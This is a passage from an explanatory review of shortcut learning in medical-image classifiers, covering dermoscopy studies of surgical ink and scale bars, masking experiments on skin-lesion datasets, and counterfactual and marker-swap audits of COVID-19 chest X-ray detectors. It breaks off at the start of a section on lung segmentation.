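Dermatologists often photograph a lesion through a dermatoscope, an instrument that magnifies the skin and makes its deeper layers visible. These dermoscopic images can contain rulers, gel bubbles, hair, dark corners, and violet ink from a surgeon's markings. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested how the ink affected a network that was approved in Europe as a medical device and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images.

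They photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) with and without surgical ink on the skin. They then cropped the images closely around the lesion to remove the ink. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Images | Melanomas caught (of 23) | Moles wrongly flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped to the lesion | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

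The ink more than tripled the false alarms, with specificity (the share of benign lesions that the network correctly clears) falling from 84.1% to 45.8%. This is good evidence that the network responds to ink, because the two sets show the same lesions and the researchers added the mark physically, not with an image generator that might have changed something else.

The AUC fell much less than the specificity did. As with the invented COVID-19 classifier, a cue can change the scores a lot without changing their ranking. Here the specificity fell mostly because the scores of some moles rose above a fixed threshold.

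Cropping did more than undo the effect of the ink. The cropped images produced 3 false alarms, compared with 17 for the images that never had ink, so most of the improvement over the unmarked set must have another cause. The lesion may have filled more of the frame after cropping, or the surrounding skin may have contained something else that raised the score. Cropping the unmarked images in the same way would have helped separate these effects from the effect of the ink, but the study did not include that comparison.

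Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common on the melanomas in the training images. Their heatmaps linked the blue markings to the false alarms, but this adds little to the experimental evidence, given the problems with saliency maps described earlier.

Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) came closest to a controlled test of the ruler explanation in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*. They digitally added six kinds of scale bar, from different manufacturers, to images of 130 lesions, again 107 moles and 23 melanomas. Including the versions without a bar, this made 910 images, which they ran through Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images.

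Without a bar, the network's specificity was 87.9%, with 13 false alarms among 107 moles. Four of the six bars lowered specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. With the worst of them, the network classified every mole as a melanoma, and the mildest of the four raised the number of false alarms to 60. The other two bars had no significant effect on specificity, and none of the six significantly changed the share of melanomas caught.

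"The model reads rulers" is therefore too broad even for this network. It responded strongly to something that four of the designs had and the other two lacked or had less of, perhaps the thickness, colour or position of the lines.

Only two of the bars significantly lowered the AUC, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520, which is close to chance. At least two of the bars that greatly reduced the specificity must therefore have left the ranking of the lesions largely intact. A clinic that always used one of those could recover much of the lost specificity by raising the threshold, but no threshold would help with the bar that lowered the AUC to 0.520.

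The result doesn't confirm the Stanford remark, because it came from a different network. It also doesn't show that this network learned to associate scale bars with cancer, since a bar that was rare in the training images could disturb the output by being unfamiliar, as a black masking rectangle can.

### Classifying moles with the mole covered

*(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues, 2019) tested how much a network could learn from everything around the lesion. If rulers and ink were the only useful cues there, a network without access to the lesion should do well only on images that contain them.

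They used 2,594 dermoscopic images from the ISIC Archive, a large public collection from several clinics, and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. They removed the medical information in steps. First they blacked out the pixels inside the lesion, leaving its outline. Then they covered the outline with a black rectangle, which still showed roughly how large the lesion was. Finally they enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 × 250 pixels in a 299 × 299 image, about 70% of the picture. At each step they trained a new network on the altered images and tested it on images altered in the same way.

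A follow-up, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020), repeated the steps and also replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of all the training images, so that every picture had the same uninformative background. The table gives the AUCs for networks trained on ISIC.

| What remained of the lesion | Tested on ISIC, real background | Tested on Atlas, real background | Tested on ISIC, averaged background |
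|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.863 | 0.835 | 0.815 |
| Outline only | 0.773 | 0.723 | 0.727 |
| Rectangle | 0.771 | 0.713 | 0.670 |
| Rectangle over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.598 |

With 70% of each picture covered, the networks still scored 0.711 on ISIC images and 0.715 on Atlas images. A network given blank images scored 0.5, as expected. The 2019 paper stresses that 0.711 is higher than the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists averaged on a published benchmark. The comparison is loose because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images and had not been trained on the collection's labels.

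The researchers retrained the network at every step, so the scores show what information the surroundings contain but not whether a network trained on whole images uses it.

The last column is the most informative, although the paper uses it mainly to show how much the networks had depended on the background. In these images the lesion is black and the background is always the same, so only the black shape and its position can vary. A network given only the lesion's outline still scored 0.727, which is partly legitimate because irregular borders are a sign of melanoma. But a rectangle scored 0.670, and an enlarged rectangle scored 0.598. The enlarged rectangle was the same size in most images, but the team centred it on the lesion, so it still showed the lesion's position in the frame. They also left rectangles that already exceeded that size unchanged, which revealed which lesions were largest.

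Lesion size is a real diagnostic sign, but only if the images share a scale. Bissoto and colleagues point out that no guideline keeps lesion sizes comparable between photographs. A lesion's size in the picture therefore depends partly on how the doctor framed it. Covering rulers would not remove this acquisition difference, because it isn't tied to a distinct object in the image.

Position and size can't explain the whole result, since the real background raised the score from 0.598 to 0.711. The 2019 paper argues that the remaining skin probably contained no medical information, because none of the standard checklists for melanoma use it. The 2020 paper, however, says the skin around a lesion may provide legitimate context.

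Bissoto and colleagues also gave networks maps of the structures that dermatologists look for inside a lesion. Adding these maps to the full image didn't improve the score, and networks that received only the maps did worse than networks that received only the skin around the lesion. The maps were fairly coarse, so this is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the results with covered lesions.

### Seven artifacts and an attempt to remove them

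The 2020 paper next examined which artifacts might be responsible. The team went through both collections by hand and recorded seven: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches stuck to the skin. They then calculated how strongly each correlated with malignancy.

The correlations were modest. No artifact, including rulers and ink, came close to explaining what the networks could learn from the surroundings. These are different images from the Stanford ones, so the result doesn't refute the ruler remark, but it shows that the remark doesn't apply to the public data most researchers used. Bissoto and colleagues offer two explanations, which can both be true. A network might combine many weak correlations into a strong one, or the real cue might be a difference in equipment or procedure that people can't see. They find the second explanation more probable.

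A network could easily detect the artifacts. Separate classifiers trained to find each one scored AUCs between 0.853 and 0.982 on ISIC images, with the highest for rulers. The ruler detector still scored 0.881 when a rectangle covered 90% of the image. A researcher who ran only this test could easily conclude that rulers were the shortcut.

To see what the lesion classifier had learned, the team picked images with a conspicuous artifact and looked up the images the network represented most similarly. The matches for an image with dark corners all had an oval silhouette, but not all had dark corners. The silhouette could also come from a gel bubble, ink or the border of a large lesion. When networks were trained with the lesion covered, they grouped images by the lesion's size and position. These results suggest that "dark corners" and "ink" may be separate names for one feature, although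 the team chose the examples, and similarity inside a network doesn't prove that a feature affects the prediction.

Finally, the team tried to make a network ignore all seven artifacts. Their method resembles the adversarial training that Janizek and colleagues used against X-ray projection, but it has a small opposing classifier for each artifact, and these classifiers take the network's internal features as input instead of its final score.

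A debiased network can score lower on ordinary test images just because it has lost a useful shortcut, so the team also built test cases called trap sets. They strengthened the correlation between the artifacts and malignancy in the training images and reversed it in the test images, so a network that relies on the artifacts will do badly. The AUCs below are for a small network, ResNet-18. The Atlas has two kinds of image, dermoscopic ones and "clinical" ones from an ordinary camera.

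| Training | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Averaged background | 0.624 | 0.705 | not tested |
| Against the seven artifacts | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

The ordinary network scored below chance on the trap test, so it had learned the artificial correlations. Training against the artifacts raised the score only to about chance, although it helped somewhat on the Atlas images. Erasing the background worked better on the trap test, but it doesn't remove hair, bubbles and rulers that lie across the lesion, as they often do.

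When both models use ResNet-18, debiasing produces a gain of 0.024 on clinical images, about the same as the standard deviation between data splits. The paper highlights a larger gain, from 0.634 to 0.701, but the 0.634 came from a different network architecture, so that comparison mixes the effect of debiasing with that of changing the network. The team also tried a larger collection of 25,331 images, with artifact labels from their own detectors, and found no improvement. They concluded that debiasing methods were "not ready" for skin-lesion models.

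Their list of artifacts also left out framing, colour and camera differences.

### Two dermatologists describe what changed

In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used counterfactual images, as the same group had done for COVID-19 detectors, and did not work from a predefined list. The figures here come from the preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*.

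The study covered five classifiers. DeepDerm reproduces the 2017 Stanford classifier with the same architecture and training data. ModelDerm is an academic system, and Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are smartphone apps. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, is a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma competition.

For each classifier, DeGrave and colleagues trained one generative network on dermoscopic images and another on clinical ones. The generator takes a real photograph and produces two versions of it, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant. In an earlier version of the technique, the generator had to make each picture resemble real images with the same prediction, so it could also change features that had no effect on the classifier. The team removed that requirement so that training would not reward irrelevant changes.

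Two board-certified dermatologists then compared the pairs without knowing which version was which or which classifier was involved. They judged which image looked more like melanoma and described every difference they saw. The final set covered 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical photographs for each classifier.

The most commonly reported change was a darker lesion, which appeared in most pairs for every classifier. Darker lesions moved the output towards malignant, as they would a dermatologist's judgement, except when ModelDerm was given dermoscopic images, which it had never trained on. Other features also made medical sense. More colours in a lesion usually counted towards malignancy, three classifiers used irregular pigment networks, and SIIM-ISIC in particular used a blue-white veil, a known sign of melanoma.

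Features of the surrounding skin were harder to justify, and their effects varied by classifier. Brown spots near the lesion counted towards cancer in some classifiers and against it in others. They might reflect age or sun exposure, but no diagnostic guideline includes them. Prominent skin grooves made Scanoma and ModelDerm more likely to classify lesions as benign. Pinker images pushed DeepDerm towards benign and Scanoma towards malignant. In clinical photographs, darker background skin consistently counted towards malignancy, most often in SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin.

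Hair usually counted towards a benign prediction in dermoscopic images and sometimes towards a malignant one in clinical images. Press coverage reported only the link to malignancy. HealthITAnalytics quoted co-author Roxana Daneshjou suggesting that a classifier might have been trained on many melanomas that happened to be on hairy skin. This could explain some of the clinical results but is the opposite of the usual dermoscopic pattern.

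The team could test the finding about colour directly, because software can change an image's colour without changing anything else. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images in their ISIC set and recorded how each classifier's output changed. The directions of the changes matched the dermatologists' descriptions, but how often people noticed a feature was a poor guide to how strongly a classifier responded to it. The dermatologists had noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC (42% of pairs), while the colour shift had its largest effect on DeepDerm, whose output fell by 0.17.

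The dermatologists had recorded pinkness as a property of the background skin, but it often extended evenly over the whole image, and the experiment's colour shift reproduced its effect. The authors therefore interpret it as lighting or colour balance. Darker background skin remains ambiguous, since the generator could be imitating a darker skin tone, a dimmer room or both. These would need different remedies, and the images don't show which explanation is right.

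The vocabulary came from the dermatologists' free descriptions, which the team merged into a standard list, with the option of adding new terms later. The team also let each counterfactual differ more from the original, until people could see the differences. A cue that strongly affects the output but is hard to see could go unrecorded, and DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that human biases may hide patterns peculiar to the classifiers. In a commentary, *Explaining counterfactual images*, Lang, Traynis and Liu (2023) credit physicians' expertise with making it possible to identify medically meaningful features in such images. That expertise also makes physicians more likely to describe a change as "pinker skin" than as "different white balance".

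DeepDerm is the closest available stand-in for the classifier in the ruler story, and the preprint does not describe rulers among its influential features. This is only weak evidence against the story, because the generator may be poor at adding and erasing rulers, and the authors warn that their method reveals little about features that are rare in the images examined.

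## 2020–2021: COVID-19 detectors checked with generated counterfactual images

Before the skin-lesion study, DeGrave's group had used generated counterfactual images to check COVID-19 detectors, which research teams built in large numbers in 2020 to recognise the disease on chest X-rays. The data behind these detectors had a worse fault than the pneumonia data from Mount Sinai and the NIH, because images from the same source usually had the same label.

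### Positives from journal figures, negatives from an archive

In mid-February 2020, Cohen, Morrison and colleagues opened the first public collection of COVID-19 radiographs for training software, which they describe in *COVID-19 Image Data Collection* (2020). They took images from the figures of journal articles, often directly from the PDF, and from websites where doctors post interesting cases. By September 2020 they had 679 frontal radiographs of 412 people from 26 countries, and 468 of the radiographs came from patients with COVID-19.

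Someone has usually cropped and shrunk a radiograph before it appears as a journal figure, and may have drawn an arrow on it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control over what happened to an image between the hospital's archive and the PDF or website. They argue that the signs of disease must have survived, because otherwise the figure would have been useless to the article. They are probably right, but the images also kept traces of the processing.

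Most of the non-COVID-19 images in Cohen's collection showed other kinds of pneumonia, so teams that wanted healthy lungs, or many negatives, had to find them elsewhere. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, list several detectors built this way. One team combined 50 COVID-19 images from Cohen's collection with 50 healthy ones from a public set on Kaggle, and reported 98% accuracy. The Kaggle images all came from children, whereas the patients in Cohen's collection were 55 years old on average, so a network could have done very well by telling adults from children.

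DeGrave and colleagues point out that popular remedies that train a network to ignore an image's source also fail when source and label match perfectly. A score that carries no information about the source would then carry none about the label. The adversarial training that Janizek and colleagues had used against projection requires the cue and the label to be at least partly separate.

Cohen and colleagues had warned that their own data were "very biased and unbalanced" and advised testing a model on patients from a continent that supplied none of its training images. In their collection, 50 of the 54 patients from Eastern Asia had COVID-19, compared with only one of the 42 from Australia and New Zealand.

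### Covering the lungs

Maguolo and Nanni tested how well a network could recognise the source of a radiograph with the lungs mostly hidden. They used Cohen's collection, which then held 144 frontal images, and took negatives from the NIH radiographs, Stanford's CheXpert and the Kaggle radiographs of children. They resized each image to 360 pixels on its shorter side and painted a black square over the centre. The largest square, 300 pixels a side, hid 69% of a square image and left a frame 30 pixels wide.

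They then trained AlexNet, an older and simpler network than most of the detectors used, to identify each image's source. They split Cohen's images into 11 groups and, as far as the records allowed, kept each doctor's uploads in a single group. The network was trained on ten groups and tested on the eleventh, so it couldn't succeed by memorising one hospital's machine. The AUCs for separating Cohen's images from each of the other sources were as follows.

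| Black square | Cohen or NIH | Cohen or CheXpert | Cohen or Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 pixels | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.993 |
| 270 pixels | 0.921 | 0.965 | 0.990 |
| 240 pixels, with contrast evened out and top and bottom cropped | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.974 |

Uncovering more of the picture didn't raise these scores, so the outer frame must have held most of what the network needed. Maguolo and Nanni had noticed that the CheXpert images looked more contrasty than the others, and they suspected that the proportions of the picture might reveal the source as well. Their processing in the last row of the table was meant to remove both cues, yet the AUC against the NIH images stayed at 0.921. (Zhang and colleagues' later finding that contrast can be a shortcut fits the suspicion, even though evening it out was not enough here.)

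When positives come from Cohen's collection and negatives from the NIH, telling the two sources apart is nearly the same task as detecting COVID-19. A detector could therefore score about 0.92 on such data without a proper view of the lungs. Maguolo and Nanni call this a minimum, because the black square also hid differences between the sources that appear in the centre of the image and have nothing to do with disease. The square left some lung visible at the margins, so pathology could account for a little of the 0.92. *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, by another group, reports a similar result with disease labels. Accuracy barely changed when networks trained on images with the lungs removed, while keeping only the lungs lowered one network's accuracy by about 2%.

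As with the covered moles, neither experiment shows that a detector trained on whole images ignores the lungs.

With the largest square, Maguolo and Nanni's network recognised only 88 of Cohen's 144 images and labelled 33 of the others as NIH images. It rarely made the opposite mistake, assigning only about 3% of the NIH images to Cohen's collection. Their explanation is that each of the three large collections has a recognisable look, while Cohen's collection, uploaded by doctors all over the world, does not.

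They trained a detector on Cohen's images and two of the other collections, with the lungs covered as before, and tested it on negatives from the remaining collection. The AUC was 0.68 when they left out the NIH images, 0.62 without CheXpert, and 0.36, well below chance, without the Kaggle children. The last figure rose only to 0.42 when they kept just each patient's images together instead of each doctor's. The network classified nearly every image in these tests as COVID-19. It seems to have learned what an NIH or a Stanford radiograph looks like and to have treated anything else as positive. A detector of this kind could flag almost everyone at a hospital that installed it.

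The cue here may be something that the negative images share and the positives lack. That would make it harder to identify, because a researcher would naturally look for something the positive images share, such as a marker or an arrow.

### Replicas of the published detectors

DeGrave and colleagues published their study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, and the figures below come from its October 2020 preprint. The team tested its own replicas of the published detectors, not the originals. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* puts the number of models audited in the hundreds. In that article, DeGrave explains that researchers usually share directions for making a model instead of the trained model, and that chance variation in training can produce a range of models from the same directions.

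They built two datasets. One imitated the published work by combining 408 radiographs of 262 people from Cohen's collection with 112,120 radiographs of 30,805 people from the NIH. The preprint's text describes all 408 as positive, but its supplement lists only 312 as positive. The other 96 make little difference, because a network that recognised only which source an image came from would still score above 0.999.

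The other dataset was meant to be fairer. The same research team had published all its images, which came from the Valencia region of Spain. It had 96,270 negative radiographs of 63,939 people from one hospital and 1,596 positive radiographs of 1,015 people from several hospitals in the regional system. Maguolo and Nanni had named the positive collection as one that could help researchers design fairer tests. However, the positives and negatives came from separate collections, which covered different periods.

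The replicas used DenseNet-121, the network in Zech and colleagues' study. The team trained each version five times on different random splits of the data, keeping each patient's images together. The internal test used held-out images from the training dataset, and the external test used the other dataset. The next paragraphs explain the two variations in the table.

| Version | Trained on | Internal AUC | External AUC |
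|---|---|---|---|
| Standard replica | NIH and Cohen | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Standard replica | Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| COVID-19 as the only output | NIH and Cohen | 0.990 | 0.74 |
| COVID-19 as the only output | Valencia | 0.998 | 0.62 |
| Positive only if a radiologist saw signs | Valencia | 0.973 | 0.74 |

DeGrave and colleagues write that the model in the top row lost half its performance, measured relative to chance (an AUC of 0.5). Its AUC fell from 0.492 above chance to 0.26 above it, a loss of 47%. By the same measure the Valencia replica lost 60%, so the shared region didn't help. The Allen School, their computer science department at the University of Washington, announced that the models' accuracy had halved, but halving an AUC of 0.992 would give 0.496, which is no better than guessing.

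Much of the drop came from an inflated internal score, as with Zech and colleagues' pooled test set. Maguolo and Nanni mention an Italian team that collected its own positives and negatives, 250 of each for training, and reached 0.80. Cohen and colleagues cite a system that scored 0.81, comparable with six human readers. The patients were different, so this is a loose comparison, but 0.76 is not far below either figure.

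### Other explanations for the drop

A drop in performance between datasets doesn't prove that a network used shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues tested several other explanations. Large networks might be especially prone to picking up accidental patterns, so they trained two simpler models, AlexNet and a logistic regression based on a weighted sum of features from a DenseNet trained only on everyday photographs. The simpler models' external AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.70, no better than the standard replica's.

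The standard replica also predicted 14 other findings, in case that helped. The version that predicted only COVID-19 did slightly worse on external images.

The two datasets define the disease differently, and this was the explanation that most needed testing. Doctors choose journal figures to illustrate a point, so a positive image from Cohen's collection probably shows visible pneumonia. The Valencia positives came from patients with a positive laboratory test, and some of their radiographs may look normal. A network could have learned real signs of COVID-19 from the journal figures and then failed on Valencia patients who had none. To test this, the team relabelled the Valencia images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The external AUC for the Valencia network rose from 0.70 to 0.74 (last row of the table). This rise could be noise, since the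 standard deviation between training runs was 0.07, and most of the gap remained anyway.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are the best remaining explanation, but they didn't test the network's starting weights in the same way. Like the published detectors, their DenseNet replicas were pretrained on everyday photographs, which the team expected to discourage overfitting. Haynes later found that this standard pretraining makes shortcuts easier to learn from small COVID-19 datasets. Networks pretrained on other chest X-rays lost significantly less performance on external data and depended less on the area outside the lungs. Pretraining on photographs can't be the whole cause, because the AlexNet replica started from random weights and also did badly on external data. Still, different starting weights might have reduced the drop in performance.

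### From markers to the diaphragm

To find out which shortcuts the replicas used, the team began with saliency maps. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares an image x with a set of reference images x′, here COVID-19-negative images from the training data. The importance of pixel i is

φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

where f is the network's output and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The method blends the image with a reference, measures how sensitive the output is to the pixel at that point, and multiplies by how much the pixel differs between the two pictures. It then averages over many references and many blends. A bright patch on the map therefore marks a place where the image differs from typical negatives in a way that matters to the network.

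To check that the maps had some connection with the network's behaviour, the team took 100 images that the network had classed as negative and replaced the 10% of pixels that the map ranked highest with the corresponding pixels from an average positive image. This moved the output significantly further than replacing a random 10%. Such a check is useful because, in an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, maps highlighted a tag that the network didn't use. The team's test is evidence that the highlighted pixels matter as a group, but not that any single object among them does.

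The maps often highlighted laterality markers, whose style differed between the positive and negative sources. They also highlighted arrows and other annotations, which appeared only in Cohen's journal figures. From the maps alone, the team would have identified the shortcut as markings on the image, much like the metal token.

But other regions were highlighted as well. In one positive image, the strongest areas were the bottom corners, outside the lungs. In another, only the diaphragm, the muscle under the lungs, was highlighted. The edges of the image and the outline of the heart also mattered in general. Radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19 in any of these places, and DeGrave and colleagues attributed their importance to differences in projection and in how the patients stood or lay.

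The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs too. The Allen School's announcement says the models ignored clinically significant signs in favour of text markers and positioning, a stronger claim than the maps can support.

### A generator that turns negatives into positives

To see what differed in these regions, DeGrave and colleagues next used CycleGAN, which translates images from one set into the style of another without matched pairs. They needed such a method because nobody had radiographs of the same patient, taken the same way, with and without COVID-19.

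CycleGAN trains four networks together. Call the negative images X and the positive images Y. A generator G turns a negative image into a positive-looking one, and a second generator F does the reverse. A discriminator D_Y receives real positives and G's products, and gives each a probability of being real. Another discriminator, D_X, does the same for negatives. The loss for G and its discriminator is

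L(G, D_Y) = average of log D_Y(Y) + average of log(1 − D_Y(G(X)))

Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to maximize this loss and the generator's weights to minimize it. If D_Y gives one of G's images a 10% chance of being real, the second term is log 0.9, or about −0.1. If G improves until D_Y gives its image a 90% chance, the term falls to log 0.1, or about −2.3. A matching loss, L(F, D_X), covers the opposite direction.

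With these losses alone, G could turn every negative into the same convincing positive, with no trace of the original patient. A third loss prevents this by requiring that a round trip end where it began:

L_cycle = average of ‖F(G(X)) − X‖ + average of ‖G(F(Y)) − Y‖

The bars denote the sum of the absolute pixel differences between two images. The full loss is the plain sum of all three parts. Training one set of these networks took about a week on a single GPU.

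The generators brightened both lungs when they turned a negative image into a positive one, and darkened them when they did the reverse. COVID-19 pneumonia brightens both lungs, so the data did contain real signs of disease that a network could learn. The generators also frequently added or removed laterality markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders. Averaging the images in each of the four collections, which needs no neural network, also showed systematic differences in the markers and borders.

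The team then tested the replicas on the altered images. The replicas' AUC was above 0.99 on the original test images. On the altered images, scored against their original labels, it was 0.14 for one dataset and 0.11 for the other, meaning that the replicas mostly ranked converted positives below converted negatives. An AUC of 0 would be a perfect reversal.

DeGrave and colleagues infer that the generator altered most of the features the classifiers used. DeGrave told Physics World something slightly different, that the classifiers looked at the features the generator changed.

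### What a reversed prediction shows

The CycleGAN loss does not include the classifier, so the generator learned whatever separates the two sets of images. It would have made the same changes if the team had never trained a COVID-19 detector. In the later skin-lesion study, by contrast, each generator targeted a particular classifier.

A detector that responded only to pale patches in the lungs would be doing what a radiologist does, while one that responded only to the style of the marker would be useless. CycleGAN changes both features at once, so it would reverse the predictions of both detectors. A reversed prediction therefore shows that the changes together were sufficient, but not which of them the detector responded to.

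It also does not show that the generator changed most of what the detector used. In the invented classifier described earlier, removing the border and the contrast reversed the decision even though the marker was still in place.

The reversed ranking probably can't be explained by the unnatural texture that generated images can have, even though the replicas had not been trained on such images. A general effect of that kind should have moved the outputs in much the same direction for both classes, blurring the ranking rather than reversing it. A reversal requires image changes that differ between the two classes.

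A subtler problem is that the round-trip loss requires only that the original image be recoverable from the altered one, although DeGrave and colleagues describe it as enforcing similarity between the two. If G erases a marker with a technician's initials, F must restore the same initials in the same place, and the loss is lower if G leaves some trace of them in the altered image. That trace need not be visible to a person. The discriminator penalises patterns it can detect, which pushes any hidden information towards faint patterns, and a classifier might respond to those. A researcher's list of visible differences between the two images may therefore omit something that affected the classifier's output. The preprint doesn't discuss this.

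The CycleGAN results therefore suggest that, besides markers, a detector may use lung brightness, annotations or borders. Finding out which it uses requires changing one feature at a time. This could be done with the generated images, by restoring the original marker and measuring how far the prediction moves back toward its original value. DeGrave and colleagues instead edited real radiographs by hand.

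### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

They swapped the laterality markers of one positive and one negative radiograph and recorded the change in the network's log odds. In another experiment, they copied the collarbones and shoulders of a negative image to its top corners, because the shoulders tend to sit higher in the frame in positive images. They repeated the shoulder test on one more radiograph. The probabilities and the counts in the last column are calculated from the published figures.

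| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability after | Random patches that did more, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Shoulders to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.008 | 4 |
| Shoulders to the top corners, another image | −8.75 | −3.33 | 0.03 | 6 |

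The marker swap lowered the log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 in the positive image, dividing the odds by about 280, and raised them by 13.85 in the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million. The first shoulder edit raised the log odds by 6.57 according to the caption, but by 6.47 when calculated from the printed outputs. Both figures correspond to a more than 600-fold increase in the odds.

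The last column comes from the control, in which the team pasted in 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-value is

p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of random patches and r is how many of them moved the output further than the real edit did. Adding 1 to both counts the real edit as one of the draws, so that p can never be zero. For the positive image p was 0.001, which is 1/1,001, so no random patch did more than the marker. For the negative image p was 0.005. Multiplying by 1,001 gives 5, so r was 4.

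Four random patches therefore raised the output by more than 13.85. The published plot shows them only as dots, without their locations. They may have included all or part of the marker, in which case they would not be evidence of another cue. If they came from somewhere else, another region of the positive image had as much influence as the marker.

A small p-value here also means less than it would in a clinical trial, because the 1,000 samples are patches of a single image, not patients. It shows that this marker mattered more than nearly any other patch of its size in that image, but not how often the same is true of other images. DeGrave and colleagues found some evidence that it isn't always true. They swapped markers in two further radiographs where the saliency map had not highlighted them, and the output moved by 0.01 and 0.09. About 250 random patches changed the output more than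 the marker did in one image, and about 900 did in the other. So the replicas responded strongly to some markers and hardly at all to others. In these few cases the saliency maps predicted which markers would have a strong effect, which is evidence in the maps' favour.

A swap also removes one marker and adds another at the same time, so the much larger effect in the negative image could come from gaining a marker of the positive style or from losing the marker that identified the negative source. Maguolo and Nanni's results make the loss a serious possibility, because their network seemed to classify any image without a familiar hospital's look as COVID-19. Covering the negative image's marker with plain background would have separated the two effects by removing the marker without adding another.

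The table's fourth column complicates the claim that the model diagnoses from the marker, because none of the four edits changed a decision at a threshold of 0.5. The positive image kept a 99% probability of COVID-19 after losing its own marker. The marker edit to the negative image raised its probability from about one in a million to just under one half, and both shoulder edits left a probability below 4%. Fewer than 2% of the images in either dataset were positive, so a sensible threshold might be far lower than 0.5, and the marker edit to the negative image would then produce a false alarm. But the network's other evidence was strong enough to outweigh the marker in the positive image and the shoulders' position in both negative ones. Some of that evidence could have been in the lungs, which none of the hand edits touched.

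### Shortcuts that could survive an external test

DeGrave and colleagues warned that shortcuts can also raise external scores, and they based this on an experiment with two cues, sex and projection. They trained networks to recognise each cue and tested them on the other dataset, where the AUC was at least 0.949 for projection and at least 0.98 for sex. Markers, by contrast, would stop working as a cue wherever their style is different.

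A shortcut can raise a network's external score only if the network recognises the cue at the new hospital and the cue is associated with the same diagnosis there as in the training data. The team measured whether the network recognised the cue, and the preprint's supplement can be used to check the association.

| | NIH (negative) | Cohen (mostly positive) | Valencia negative | Valencia positive |
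|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP projection | 40.0% | 26.0% | 4.7% | 58.1% |
| Women | 43.5% | 35.8% | 50.9% | 43.2% |
| Average age | 46.9 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 61.2 |

Projection was associated with COVID-19 in opposite directions in the two datasets. In Valencia the positive images were far more often AP, as one would expect of sicker patients, and a model given only the projection would score 0.77. In the NIH and Cohen data the positives were less often AP, partly because the team had excluded radiographs of patients lying down, and the same rule would score 0.43, worse than chance. (Cohen's column includes the 96 images without COVID-19, but even if all his AP images were positive, 34% of the positives would be AP, still below the NIH's 40%.) The positives were also older than the negatives in one dataset and younger in the other.

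In both datasets, the share of women is roughly eight percentage points lower among the positives than among the negatives. A model that used only the patient's sex would score about 0.54 in either, so sex makes a small contribution.

So projection probably lowered the external scores in this study, and sex could have raised them only slightly. The warning still holds for pairs of hospitals where projection is associated with COVID-19 in the same direction. The remaining candidate is the patients' position in the frame. The average images suggest that it differs between positives and negatives in a similar way in both datasets, and the shoulder edits show that the network responded to it in at least two radiographs. Nobody measured how much of the 0.76 it accounts for.

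DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, because about half of it disappeared on external images and shortcuts may explain part of the rest. The drop is well supported, but the role of shortcuts in the rest is a reasonable guess. Genuine signs in the lungs could account for from nearly none to nearly all of the remaining 0.26.

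The data could not have settled the question, because DeGrave and Janizek had no way to match sick and healthy patients, as Badgeley and colleagues did for hip fractures. No NIH patient had COVID-19, and every patient in Valencia's positive collection did. According to Physics World, DeGrave and Janizek advise that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images.

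## 2021–2023: COVID-19 detectors after the markers were cropped out

If COVID-19 detectors rely on markers, arrows and printed text, the obvious remedy is to erase everything outside the lungs before training, which developers call *lung segmentation*. One network marks the lung pixels, software blackens the rest, and a second network learns to diagnose from what remains. *Classification of COVID-19 on chest X-Ray images using Deep Learning model* (2021) gives two arguments for this. The first is that, by its estimate, 30% of the COVID-19 images contain ECG leads, wires, pacemakers and similar objects, which a network could use to score well. The second concerns negative images that came from children.

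Lung segmentation only partly removes cues from medical devices and patient age. Leads and wires often cross the lungs, and a child's lungs still look like a child's after the background is removed.

### Recognising the source from the lungs

*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) compared networks trained on whole radiographs with networks trained on lungs alone. The 2,678 images showed COVID-19, other kinds of pneumonia, or normal lungs. Cohen's collection supplied 418 of the 503 COVID-19 images. Another 2,000 images, none with COVID-19, came from a pneumonia challenge run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

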